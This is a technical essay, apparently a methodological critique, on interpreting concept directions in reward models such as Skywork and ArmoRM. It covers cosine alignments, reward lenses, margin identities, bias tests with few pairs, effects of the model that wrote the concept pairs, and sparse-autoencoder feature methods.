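### Is the stretching information?

Another reply is that stretching is possible but not arbitrary. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure should be unaffected by rotations and uniform scaling, but not by every invertible change. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so a network trained on stretched activations would learn something different. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar directions of largest variation, and a measure unaffected by any stretching can't detect this similarity.

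Kornblith and colleagues also prove that when activations have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same value for any two full-rank representations. Eldagla and colleagues' 550 concept pairs contain 1,100 texts, and Skywork's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so such a measure would be useless on those texts.

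Yao and colleagues consider the related objection that training produces one specific set of weights, so the angles in those weights are facts about the model developers will use. They agree, but say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion from an angle that depends on the choice of coordinates must show that the angle is stable across training runs. Refitting a direction on stored activations doesn't test this. Eldagla and colleagues refitted a shared preference direction with ten random seeds and got a cosine of 0.9999, but every fit used the same frozen Skywork activations. A proper test would train several reward models on the same data and compare the alignments.

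These replies answer the objection that the cosine is arbitrary, but they don't show that it measures how much a model rewards a concept. Kornblith and colleagues give a reason to think that lengths in raw coordinates carry information. Even so, a step of length 1 along the confidence direction may change confidence by more or less than a step of length 1 along the verbosity direction changes verbosity.

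### Within one layer

For two directions from the same layer of the same model, the cosine is well defined if the researcher handles the final gains correctly. Its sign is the safest part to rely on when comparing a concept with the head. Its size depends on the metric, and so does the random-direction baseline. The baseline's standard deviation of 1/√d assumes that random directions are spread evenly in raw coordinates. Stretching the coordinates would make that spread uneven, so a statement such as "27 standard deviations from zero" also depends on the choice of metric.

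The angle between two readouts also depends on the metric, which is another reason not to conclude much from the near-right angles between ArmoRM's weight vectors.

### Across layers and the reward lens

Nadaf's library includes a reward lens, which estimates how far the reward has developed at each layer. It is a version of the logit lens, a technique that applies a language model's output layer to its intermediate activations. For layer ℓ, with activation h_ℓ, the reward lens computes

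lens_ℓ = w_r·h_ℓ + b.

The difference between the lens values for the chosen and rejected answers gives an estimated margin at each layer. Nadaf used these estimates to find that Skywork's margin reaches half its final value at about 0.90 of the model's depth. On helpfulness pairs, this depth varied more on ArmoRM (a standard deviation of 0.26) than on Skywork (0.13).

Yao and colleagues warn that two layers with vectors of the same length need not have matching coordinates. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream largely prevents this mismatch. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so any change of coordinates must be the same at every layer for the sums to work. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026), a study of how language models make hidden information available for answers, describes equivalent networks whose activations are scaled differently at each layer. But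 such a network would have to rescale the running vector between layers, and a standard Llama model has no operation that does this.

Even with matching coordinates, the lens has a problem of scale because it omits the final normalisation at intermediate layers, although the real reward depends on h/s. Suppose the estimated margin is 2 halfway through a model and 8 at the end, while s is 10 and then 40 for both answers. The unnormalised margin at the halfway layer is a quarter of its final value, but the normalised margin already equals its final value (2/10 = 8/40). Activations usually grow with depth, and when they do, the lens can overestimate how deep in the model the margin reaches half its final value.

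Finding where the margin reaches half its final value requires comparing absolute magnitudes across layers. This contradicts Nadaf's defence of the omission, which is that it affects only absolute magnitudes and that the library never compares these across layers. Nadaf's report that normalising at every layer hardly changes the measured depths is a better defence.

A more serious problem is that w_r is the wrong readout for middle layers. The 0.90 figure therefore shows when the difference between two answers aligns with the reward head, but not when Skywork has computed which answer is better.

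The appropriate readout for an earlier layer takes the remaining layers into account. Mazaheri uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which averages over many texts how a small change at layer ℓ changes the final activation. If J_ℓ is the resulting matrix, a reward version would compare directions at layer ℓ with

w_ℓ = J_ℓᵀ (g ⊙ w_r),

where J_ℓᵀ is J_ℓ with its rows and columns swapped. (This ignores how the final normalisation responds to a change in length.) The vector w_ℓ changes with the coordinates exactly as a readout should. The reward lens amounts to assuming that J_ℓ is the identity matrix, or in other words that later layers pass everything through unchanged. That is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model and a poor one in the middle.

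Accounting for the later layers still doesn't show what the model uses. In Mazaheri's experiments on the language model Qwen3.6-27B, three components at the same layer changed the lens reading by amounts within 12 percent of one another, but their effects on the model's answers differed by a factor of 7.4.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models learn harmful preferences, also uses raw angles. It reports the average angle at each layer between chosen and rejected answers over 799 pairs, and between each group of answers and the head. An angle to the head of less than 90 degrees means a positive reward in any coordinates, though the reward's zero point is arbitrary. The angle between chosen and rejected answers can change from layer to layer because of a component that both answers share. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart and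 (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90 degrees apart, but both pairs differ by (0, 2).

### Across models

Comparing directions from separately trained models is harder, and the reply about rotations doesn't help. We can rotate one model's coordinates without rotating the other's. Neither model's rewards change, but the cosine between a confidence direction from the first and one from the second can take any value from −1 to 1. Because the models were trained separately, we have no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one to correspond to coordinate 17 in the other. If their activations have different numbers of dimensions, the dot product is undefined.

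Directions can still be compared in raw coordinates between models that share their layers, such as ArmoRM and FsfairX, because both use the same coordinates. Skywork's coordinates are probably also still related to those of the Llama chat model it started from, though training may have changed them.

Nadaf's comparison of alignments on Skywork and ArmoRM avoids the most serious part of this problem because it compares each concept direction with the head of its own model, so rotating either model's coordinates doesn't change its alignments. But the sizes of the alignments are comparable across models only if lengths mean the same thing in both. If one model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, its concept directions will tend to share those directions, and their alignments may all be high or all be low. The order of concepts within one model is therefore more informative than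 the gap between 0.340 for agreement on Skywork and 0.074 on ArmoRM. The gap is also harder to interpret because ArmoRM has no single head.

Kornblith and colleagues use centred kernel alignment to compare two models without matching their axes. The method computes how similar each pair of examples is within each model, then compares the two tables of similarities. It can match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, but it compares whole representations and can't show whether two models reward confidence to the same degree.

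Nadaf instead compares the reward lens curves of the two models. Each curve has one number per layer, so the models' axes don't need to match. On one representative pair for each of three categories, the correlation between Skywork's and ArmoRM's curves was 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.84 for correctness and 0.81 for safety. These correlations are weak evidence of similarity, because any two curves that start near zero and rise towards the end will be highly correlated. Comparing the scores that two directions give to the same answers avoids both problems, since scores have no axes to match and a large set of answers leaves room for the scores to differ.

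## Does alignment say more than that the pairs were ranked correctly?

At the final layer, one can calculate a direction's alignment with the reward head from the average reward margin of the pairs and two vector lengths. Anyone who can run the reward model can therefore find the sign of the alignment without looking at activations.

### The margin identity

Suppose the stored activations come from just before the reward head, after the final normalisation. Each pair's margin is then m_i = w_r·δ_i, where δ_i is the difference between the two activations. Averaging over the pairs gives m̄ = w_r·δ̄, and since the concept direction is v = δ̄/|δ̄|,

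alignment = v·w_r / |w_r| = m̄ / (|w_r| |δ̄|).

The alignment is the average margin divided by the product of the lengths of the head and the average difference. In the toy model with head (0.6, 0.8, 0), the margins are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0, which average 1.2. The head has length 1 and the average difference, (2, 0, 0), has length 2, so the alignment is 1.2/(1 × 2) = 0.6, as before.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* gives enough numbers to check the link between angles and margins for two Skywork-Reward-V2 models. In the Llama-based model, the head has length 0.992. The average activation of harmful answers has length 144.4 and a cosine of −0.0487 with the head, while the average for sound answers has length 145.2 and a cosine of 0.2090. Multiplying the head length, activation length and cosine gives average rewards of −6.98 for harmful answers and 30.09 for sound ones, ignoring any constant.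 The harmful average minus the sound average is −37.07, and the reported average margin is −37.06. For the Qwen-based model, the calculated and reported margins are both −20.74.

Because lengths are positive, the alignment always has the same sign as the average margin. In preference pairs, the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, which training is meant to make positive. A positive alignment on preference pairs therefore shows only that the model scores chosen answers higher on average. The average can be negative even when the model ranks most pairs correctly, as with margins of 1, 1, 1 and −6. The alignments that Eldagla and colleagues measured on PRISM and Community Alignment had to be positive if Skywork's average margin on those pairs was positive.

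The identity is approximate for Nadaf's table because Nadaf takes activations before the final normalisation and leaves out the gains. The slopes, which include the normalisation, have the same signs as the alignments for all six concepts on both models.

### What the activations add

The length of the average difference, |δ̄|, can't be computed from the scores. Dividing the margin by this length gives a measure of how much of the average difference lies along the head. In the toy example, the formatting error changed the average difference to (2, 0, 4), which has length 4.47. The head gives the third coordinate zero weight, so all three margins stay the same, but the alignment drops from 0.6 to 0.27. A low alignment can therefore mean that the model hardly rewards the concept, or that the two sides also differ consistently in something that doesn't affect the score.

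The alignment can also hide a large change in the rewards. As a control, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* fine-tuned the Llama-based model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer labelled chosen. On 799 test pairs of harmful and sound answers, the average margin shrank from −37.06 to −2.98. The typical distance between the activations for the two answers in a pair, calculated from the published lengths and angles, also fell from about 70 to about 10. The average difference can't be longer than the typical one, so the alignment after fine-tuning is at least 2.98/(0.99 × 10), or 0.30, in size. Since no alignment can exceed 1, it fell by at most a factor of about three, while the margin fell by a factor of twelve. A developer who tracked only the alignment would have missed most of the change, which matters because the scale of the rewards affects how strongly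 they influence a chatbot in training.

The measured alignment also depends on the number of pairs. With few pairs, noise lengthens the average difference, since E|δ̄|² = |μ|² + T/n, but does not systematically raise the average margin, so the measured alignment tends to be too close to zero. If |μ|² is a tenth of the variance T, the measured alignment is roughly 58 percent of its true size with five pairs and about 95 percent with 100. Two concepts with the same true alignment can therefore have different measured alignments just because one has more pairs. Nadaf's table doesn't list the number of pairs or the separability score |δ̄| for each concept. With the separability scores, readers could recover the approximate average margins.

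A long average difference does not by itself indicate influence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the separation between positive and negative activations with steering success for 50 behaviours in language models and found no meaningful relationship.

### Testing the sign

The identity also shows a weakness in the random-direction baseline, which depends on the number of dimensions but not on the number of pairs. In the unmodified Llama-based model, a typical pair of harmful and sound answers has a margin of about −37 and a difference of length 70. A direction from that one pair would have an alignment of about −0.53, or 34 standard deviations from zero. Judged against the baseline, this would be overwhelming evidence, although one pair can't show that the model generally prefers sound answers.

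A better test of the sign uses the margins. The 799 pairs have an average margin of −37.06 and a standard deviation of 13.31, so the standard error of the average is 13.31/√799, or 0.47. This test accounts for how much the margins vary and how many pairs there are. It also works for reward models that developers can access only through a scoring interface.

### Why the slope repeats the cosine

If Nadaf's dose-response test adds αv immediately before the head, the result is

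change in reward = w_r·(αv) = α × |w_r| × alignment.

The slope is therefore the alignment multiplied by the length of the head, so dividing the slope by the alignment should give the same number for every concept. The table shows this ratio, calculated from Nadaf's published figures.

| Concept | Skywork, slope/alignment | ArmoRM, slope/alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2.95 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 2.82 | 0.062 |
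| Helpfulness | 2.92 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 2.87 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 2.93 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 2.90 | 0.079 |

On Skywork, the ratio of slope to cosine varies by less than 5 percent across the six concepts. This variation probably comes from the normalisation and its gains, which affect the slopes but not the cosines. Given the six cosines and the slope for one concept, we can predict the other five slopes to within a few percent, so the dose-response test adds little to the cosines on this model.

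*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the same reasoning for language models. Because the output layer is roughly linear, the effect of adding a direction depends mainly on the result of applying the output layer to that direction alone.

The straightness of the curves is no better as evidence that Skywork represents agreement linearly, because a linear head gives a straight line for any direction. In the toy model, the positive and negative answers have the same average along (0, 1, 0). Pushing along that direction with doses from −2 to 2 still changes the reward by −1.6 to 1.6, in a straight line with slope 0.8, which is steeper than the slope of 0.6 for the concept direction.

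The final normalisation can make the reward respond nonlinearly to a push, but only if the push is large compared with the activation. If the activation has length 100, a push of length 2 changes that length by at most 2 percent, so the normalisation divides by almost the same number. On Skywork, the largest push towards agreement raised the reward by about 2, less than half of 4.5, the smallest average margin Nadaf measured on RewardBench pairs.

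The curve would flatten at much larger α. As α grows, h + αv points more and more along v, and the normalisation divides out the extra length. The reward approaches √d (g ⊙ w_r)·v + b, which is the same for every answer. Whether a dose-response curve at the final layer looks straight therefore depends mostly on the range of α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the corresponding large-α limit for a language model's next-token probabilities under difference-in-means steering.

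### Why ArmoRM's ratios vary

ArmoRM's highest ratio is more than twice its lowest, because the alignments use the plain average of its 19 weight vectors while the slopes come from the real, gated model. If w̄ is the average and w(x) the real direction for prompt x, then apart from the normalisation,

slope / alignment = |w̄| × (w(x)·v) / (w̄·v).

The ratio is constant across concepts only if w(x) is proportional to w̄, or if the two happen to differ by the same factor on all six directions. The ratio varies, so the slope adds information to the cosine on ArmoRM, unlike on Skywork, and is the better measure of what the model rewards.

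The plain average also gives every rating the same weight, whether or not it is informative for the texts in question. An audit posted on LessWrong, *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, found that only one of the 19 ratings predicted human judgements better than chance on the hh-rlhf preference data, compared with 17 or 18 on RewardBench and HelpSteer2.

### Is agreement copied into the reward?

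Nadaf's claim that Skywork's reward contains a "near-pure linear copy" of agreement rests on an alignment of 0.340 and a slope of about 1. The slope is in reward units per unit of activation, so a value of 1 has no special meaning and doesn't show a one-to-one relationship. Multiplying every reward by ten would make it 10. A direction that exactly copied the reward head would have an alignment of 1 and, judging by the ratios above, a slope of about 2.9, both roughly three times the values for agreement.

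Only about 12 percent of the agreement direction's squared length lies along the head, and the rest of the direction has no effect on the score. This share is still far more than the 0.024 percent expected for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

### The confidence and hedging puzzle

Skywork's alignment is 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging. If the two directions were exact opposites, their alignments would be equal in size and opposite in sign. They don't have to be exact opposites, though. If two directions have alignments a and b, the cosine between them can be anywhere in the range

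ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Given cosines of 0.261 and 0.245 with the reward head, the cosine between the confidence and hedging directions could be anywhere from −0.87 to almost 1. The two directions could be about 151 degrees apart, nearly opposite, and still share a small positive component along the head. By the identity, that shared component would mean that Skywork scores the positive answers higher on average in both sets of pairs.

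The labels may be responsible. A direction points from the negative answers to the positive ones, so if the hedging set counted the direct answer as positive, its alignment would reflect a preference for directness. The package page for Nadaf's library describes the concept module but doesn't show the pairs. Printing them would show which answers count as positive in each set.

Another possibility is that the positive answers in both sets are better in other ways, such as being more complete. Eldagla and colleagues found a strong overlap among concepts related to quality. They measured it with the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set contains. It ranges from 1, if all the directions are the same, to the number of directions, if they are all at right angles and count equally. The effective rank was 3.48 for all eleven concepts and only 1.54 for the five quality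 concepts. For an experiment that needed distinct concepts, they kept only diversity from the quality group. If Nadaf's six directions also share a "good answer" component, all six would align positively with the head, whichever concepts they are named after.

Skywork could also reward each property where it fits, such as confidence on easy questions and hedging on hard ones. Fein and colleagues saw a pattern like this in newer reward models after removing a hedging direction. If the two sets use different prompts, Skywork could then have a positive average margin on both without contradiction.

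The cosine between the two directions would help distinguish these explanations. A value near −0.87 would mean the directions are nearly opposite apart from their shared component along the head. A clearly positive value would suggest a mislabelled set or a shared quality component. Reading the pairs with their scores would help even more.

### Two pairs for each bias

To test directly for biases, Nadaf's library subtracts the neutral answer's reward from the biased answer's reward and reports Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive d means the model gives biased answers higher rewards on average. The p-values below come from an ordinary t-test, using d and the number of pairs.

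| Bias | Pairs | Skywork d (p) | ArmoRM d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 (0.19) | −0.02 (0.98) |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 (0.21) | +2.40 (0.18) |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 (0.41) | +0.91 (0.42) |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 (0.08) | −11.92 (0.04) |

A fifth test, for repetition, has only one pair. A single difference has no variation, so the library reports an infinite d, which Nadaf marks as an artefact.

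By the usual standards, values of d above 0.8 are large. With two pairs, however, d mainly measures how similar the two differences are. If they are a and b, then

d = (a + b) / (√2 |a − b|).

Skywork's d of −5.82 for sycophancy means that one difference was about 1.28 times the other, and for ArmoRM's −11.92 the ratio was about 1.13. Differences of −0.010 and −0.0113 would give almost the same d as −10 and −11.3, so ArmoRM's larger value doesn't show that it penalises flattery more strongly. Only ArmoRM's sycophancy result is significant at the 5 percent level, and one significant result out of eight is weak evidence. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias.

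Nadaf highlights the contrast between the models on confidence and formatting, which Skywork appears to penalise and ArmoRM to reward, but none of these four results is distinguishable from zero. The package page also shows sample output for Skywork in which authoritative answers score 0.12 higher than hedged ones. That sample only illustrates the output format, and the measured result has the opposite sign.

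The identity helps explain how the confidence test can disagree with the confidence alignment. Both depend on differences between rewards. The alignment is positive if the positive answers scored higher on average in one set of pairs, and d is negative if the authoritative answers scored lower in another set. If "positive" means "authoritative" in the first set, Skywork gave higher rewards to authoritative answers in one set and to hedged answers in the other. More pairs could resolve that disagreement, but the activations can't.

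### Where the measurements can surprise us

Defenders of Nadaf's measurements can point out that the identity applies only at the final layer. If researchers add a direction at an earlier layer, the change passes through attention and MLP sublayers before it reaches the head. These sublayers may amplify, cancel or reverse the change, so the cosine with w_r no longer determines the slope. The effect can also differ from one answer to another.

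Work on steering language models shows what such tests could measure. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a line through the average effect at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, much as Nadaf does, but also counts the examples where steering has the opposite of the intended effect. This count would be of little use at a reward model's final layer, because the head is fixed and linear, so adding a direction has the same effect on every answer's reward, apart from the normalisation. At a middle layer, it could show whether a confidence direction raises the reward generally or only for some kinds of question. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked only in later layers, where the output layer could already read the concept. Steering at earlier layers had no effect, even though the concept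 was present there. A steep slope at a middle layer of a reward model would therefore be a real finding, unlike the straight lines at the final layer.

The other limit is that the answer labeled positive in a concept pair need not be the better one. The sign of the alignment is therefore informative, although it can depend on which language model wrote the pairs. Researchers could still have learned the sign from the scores alone. They need the activations to go beyond those pairs, because a direction can also score answers that weren't used to extract it, and the identity doesn't determine how it will rank them.

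## Does the direction belong to the concept or to the text that produced it?

Researchers often have another language model write the concept pairs. The pairs define what a confident or repetitive answer looks like, and any habit the writer follows in every pair remains after averaging. Eldagla and colleagues tested how much the writer matters by having two models write pairs for the same six concepts.

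### Same instructions, two writers

The two models answered the same prompts. They were apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the study's two concept libraries. Eldagla and colleagues ran all the answers through Skywork, extracted one direction per concept from each writer's pairs, and took the cosine between each concept's two directions. To measure split-half reliability, they also split each writer's pairs into halves, extracted a direction from each half, and took the cosine between those directions.

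| Concept | Cosine between writers | Split-half reliability, each writer | Cosine expected if only noise differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 / 0.945 | 0.94 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 / 0.952 | 0.98 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 / 0.942 | 0.98 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 / 0.986 | 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 / 0.981 | 0.99 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 / 0.981 | 0.99 |

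Directions from two halves of one writer's pairs agree closely. If small samples were the only reason the writers' directions differed, the halves should differ even more, since each has half as many pairs. The last column accounts for this difference in sample size. If the halves have a cosine of r, two full-sized sets from the same writer should have a cosine of about R = 2r/(1 + r), by the Spearman-Brown formula from psychological testing. For two writers with the same underlying direction but different amounts of noise, the expected cosine is √(R_1 R_2). All six observed cosines between writers are lower than expected, and four are much lower.

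The average cosine between writers is 0.667, but repetition pulls it down. The other five concepts average 0.85.

High split-half reliability shows that a direction is repeatable, but not that it represents the named concept. Both halves come from the same writer, so they share the writer's habits. The formatting error in LoRe's data, which put brackets around every rejected answer, would have produced a split-half reliability close to 1.

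### How both writers can be right

Eldagla and colleagues read the repetition pairs and found that the answers meant to be repetitive were repetitive in both sets. The two directions can still have a negative cosine because repetition always comes with other changes to the answer. Suppose one writer lengthens a complete answer by adding repeated sentences, while the other shortens the answer by repeating one sentence in place of the rest. If the first coordinate stands for repetition and the second for completeness, the average differences might be (1, 1.3) and (1, −1.3). Repetition increases equally in both, but their cosine is −0.26, close to the measured value. A reward head along the second coordinate would appear to reward repetition in the first set and penalise it in the second.

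The negative cosine suggests that the writers' side effects were opposed, and larger than the repetition the two sets shared. Unrelated side effects could have lowered the cosine towards zero but not below it.

For the other concepts, the effect on reward alignment depends on whether the differences between writers lie along the reward head. The confidence direction from Sonnet 4.5's pairs has an alignment of 0.252. A second direction with a cosine of 0.758 to it could have an alignment anywhere from −0.44 to 0.82. If the differences between writers were unrelated to the reward, the second alignment would be about 0.19.

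Eldagla and colleagues repeated one set of measurements with the second writer's directions, using the direction fitted to participants' choices instead of the reward head. The order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity, which had passed the significance test with a cosine of 0.06, no longer passed. They conclude that a significant result for a single concept holds only for the model that wrote its pairs.

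### Eleven names for three or four directions

Different concepts can also have nearly the same direction, which is why the eleven-concept library has an effective rank of only 3.48 and its five quality concepts only 1.54. One way to compute the effective rank of k directions is to put the cosines between all of them in a k × k table and find the table's eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_k, which add up to k. Dividing each by k gives shares p_i that add up to 1, and

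effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

Two directions with cosine c have eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. At right angles, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. Safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so their shares are 0.99 and 0.01, and their effective rank is only 1.06. (Eldagla and colleagues define the measure by singular values, whose squares are these eigenvalues. Their published figures fit the squared version better.)

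Five directions would have an effective rank of 1.54, like the quality concepts, if every two of them had a cosine of about 0.89.

The safety and values directions may not be distinguishable. With a split-half reliability of 0.95, which is typical of the six concepts in the table, directions extracted from two separate sets of safety pairs by the same writer would have an expected cosine of 0.97. The cosine between the safety and values directions is about the same.

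The directions for helpfulness, factuality, values, safety and diversity have alignments between 0.41 and 0.49 with Skywork's head, while those for creativity, repetition and sycophancy have alignments between −0.38 and −0.40. A single shared "good answer" component, positive in the first group and negative in the second, would produce much of this pattern. It would also explain why Skywork seems to penalise creativity, if the creative answers in the pairs were worse answers to the question.

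Even the twelve concepts that Eldagla and colleagues later chose to be more distinct had an effective rank of only 5.19.

### Two studies of the same reward model

Two studies, one by Nadaf and one by Eldagla and colleagues, measured concepts on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, using differences in means and the same reward head. They found nearly the same alignment for confidence, 0.261 and 0.252. For helpfulness, Nadaf found 0.290 and Eldagla and colleagues found 0.494.

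The agreement on confidence is weaker evidence than it looks. Two directions can each have an alignment of about 0.25 with the reward and still be at right angles to each other, so the studies may have measured different things that Skywork happens to reward about equally.

The most likely explanation for the gap in helpfulness is the text used to produce the directions. "More helpful" could mean more complete, more accurate or better suited to the request, and each meaning would give a different direction. Sampling noise could also explain the gap, since Nadaf's value is 59 percent of the other study's, roughly the shrinkage expected from five noisy pairs. But noise should have lowered Nadaf's alignment for confidence too, and that is slightly higher than the other study's. Any difference in how the studies treat the final normalisation probably matters little, because Nadaf's ratios of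 slope to alignment are steady.

The two studies' results differ more sharply for concepts with similar names. Nadaf's agreement direction has an alignment of +0.340, while the sycophancy direction of Eldagla and colleagues has −0.401. Verbosity has +0.323 in Nadaf's study, and repetition has −0.394 in the other. These results need not conflict, since agreeing with a user who is right is different from flattering one who is wrong. But a reader who saw only the names could conclude from one study that Skywork rewards agreeable, wordy answers and from the other that it penalises them.

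Running both sets of pairs through both programs and comparing the four alignments for each concept could find the cause. The text is responsible if the alignments change with the pairs, and the code is responsible if they change with the program. The experiment would take little compute, since the concept pairs make up only about 1 percent of the texts that Eldagla and colleagues processed.

### Pairs that nobody designed

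Ordinary preference pairs are harder still to interpret, because the two answers differ in many properties at once and nobody chose which. Averaging the pairs also hides rare differences. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, a public preference dataset used to train the Olmo language models. They found small groups of pairs in which the chosen answer flattered users who proposed speculative physics, or included links when the topic was sensitive. Such groups often made up about 0.1 percent of the data. A difference that appears in one pair in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its size to the difference in means, yet a language model trained on the data still learned these behaviours.

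### Splitting the difference into features

Instead of one average direction, a sparse autoencoder gives a long list of them. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_M d_M.

The vectors d_i are the features, M is usually several times the number of coordinates in h, and the training allows only a small number of the activities z_i to be above zero for any one text. If the autoencoder works on the activation that enters the reward head, the reward margin of a pair becomes

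m ≈ Σ (z_i⁺ − z_i⁻)(w_r·d_i),

where z_i⁺ and z_i⁻ are the activities for the chosen and rejected answers. Each term is one feature's contribution to the margin. Researchers don't have to name a concept or write pairs for it in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used this approach on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety pairs. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, taken from three quarters of the way through the model. With A_i⁺ and A_i⁻ as the total activity of feature i over all chosen and all rejected answers, they ranked features by the size of

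s_i = (A_i⁺ − A_i⁻) / (A_i⁺ + A_i⁻ + C),

where the constant C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that received a 5. This step discards features that separate chosen from rejected answers for some unrelated reason, which a difference in means cannot do.

To test the 32 features, the researchers used them to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, reversed their labels, and retrained the reward model. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench after retraining with 5 percent of the labels reversed.

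| How they picked the pairs to reverse | Safety (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By reward margin | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features identified pairs that mattered for safety and little else. Removing the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 percent. This result is less convincing because removing pairs at random raised accuracy to as much as 93.0 percent. Shi and colleagues did not compare the features with a single safety direction, which might have found many of the same pairs.

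The features also depend on the training text. When Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on general web text, without the safety data, removing 4 percent of the pairs lowered safety accuracy to 90.3 percent. GPT-4o's descriptions of the features can also be misleading. It described feature 11702 as emphasising respect and the avoidance of harm, but the feature was more active in rejected answers, so the method counts it as a sign of unsafe behaviour. This is probably because the training data includes harmless requests for which the rejected answer was a needless refusal, such as refusing to explain a move in a video game.

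### Features for auditing a dataset

Bhalla and colleagues used features to predict what a language model would learn from Dolci. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped the pairs by topic. For each topic, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in chosen than in rejected answers, and subtracted the same difference for the rest of the dataset. Without the subtraction, many features could look preferred just because chosen answers were longer across all topics. They kept only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data.

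They compared these predictions with the effect of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in how much each group of features changed. When they started from types of prompt instead of types of answer, the figure was 58 percent. In the audit, they also found pairs that trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training.

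Bhalla and colleagues also compared features directly with linear probes. They tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, tables or emoji. A probe trained to detect one habit acted as a general style detector, so filtering the data with it reduced the other habits as well. Sparse features had less effect on the other habits, but they also reduced the target habit less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had split each habit into several features, perhaps one for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX, which would make a single feature too narrow to capture the whole habit.

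### Features inside the reward model

SARM, the reward model from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, computes its score from sparse features. A frozen autoencoder extracts them from the middle layer of a Llama model, whose later layers are removed. Each feature's weight in the reward head shows exactly how that feature affects the score, without the need to compute a cosine. A version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork v0.2, which was trained on nearly the same preference data. Replacing the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped.

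A feature's label can be inaccurate even when its weight is exact. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a stock closing line inviting further questions. The paper acknowledges that features are not guaranteed to match the concepts people care about.

Training an autoencoder can take minutes or hours. Eldagla and colleagues trained one on about 63,000 activations in 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU. Shi and colleagues needed about 15 GPU-hours, including feature extraction, and Nadaf estimates 8 to 24 hours per layer. Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so part of every margin can't be attributed to any feature.

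### Which remedies help

Giving both answers the same content is the most direct way to keep a writer's habits out of a direction. Fein and colleagues did this for hedging by adding a fixed phrase to one answer in each pair. The method suits properties that can be added or removed mechanically, but it can't work for helpfulness, which depends on the content. It also doesn't prevent overlap between concepts, since the hedging direction still accounted for about three quarters of the reward gap on a general benchmark.

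Using several writers helps if their habits are unrelated. Suppose directions from any two writers have a cosine of c. The average of G such directions then has a cosine of

√(Gc / (1 + (G − 1)c))

with the part they all share. For confidence, with c = 0.758, this is 0.87 for one writer, 0.93 for two and 0.96 for four. The formula doesn't apply to repetition, where c is negative. Averaging those two directions would conceal the disagreement, so it would be better to read the pairs and split the concept in two. Averaging also keeps any habit that all the writers share, which is a particular risk if they come from the same developer.

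Eldagla and colleagues recommend either averaging over several writers or using one and reporting which. Reporting the writer is easy, but it doesn't correct for any effect the writer has on the direction. Publishing the pairs as well would let others check whether "helpfulness" meant the same thing in two studies.

Finally, one can subtract what a concept shares with general quality. If a concept direction has alignment a, the quality direction has alignment b, and the cosine between them is c, then the alignment of what remains is

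(a − bc) / √(1 − c²).

Subtracting the values direction, as a stand-in for quality, lowers the safety direction's alignment with the reward from 0.42 to about −0.06. The remainder has only 4 percent of the safety direction's squared length, and sampling noise of the size found in the writer experiment could account for most of it, so the drop doesn't show that safety has no effect on Skywork's reward. The subtraction would be more informative for confidence or formatting if they overlap less with quality, but it can still remove too much. If people prefer confident answers partly for their confidence, a quality direction taken from their preferences will contain some confidence, and subtracting it will make the model appear to reward confidence less than it does.

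## When two directions differ as vectors but score answers alike

The cosine measures how similar the coordinates of two directions are. For a reward model, it often matters more whether two directions give similar scores to the same answers. Eldagla and colleagues fitted reward directions to the choices of large groups of people and found directions that scored answers alike even though the cosine between them was close to zero.

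### The population direction

Eldagla and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward model could learn individual people's preferences. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, leaves Skywork frozen and gives user u the reward

r_u = h·V(w̄ + a_u).

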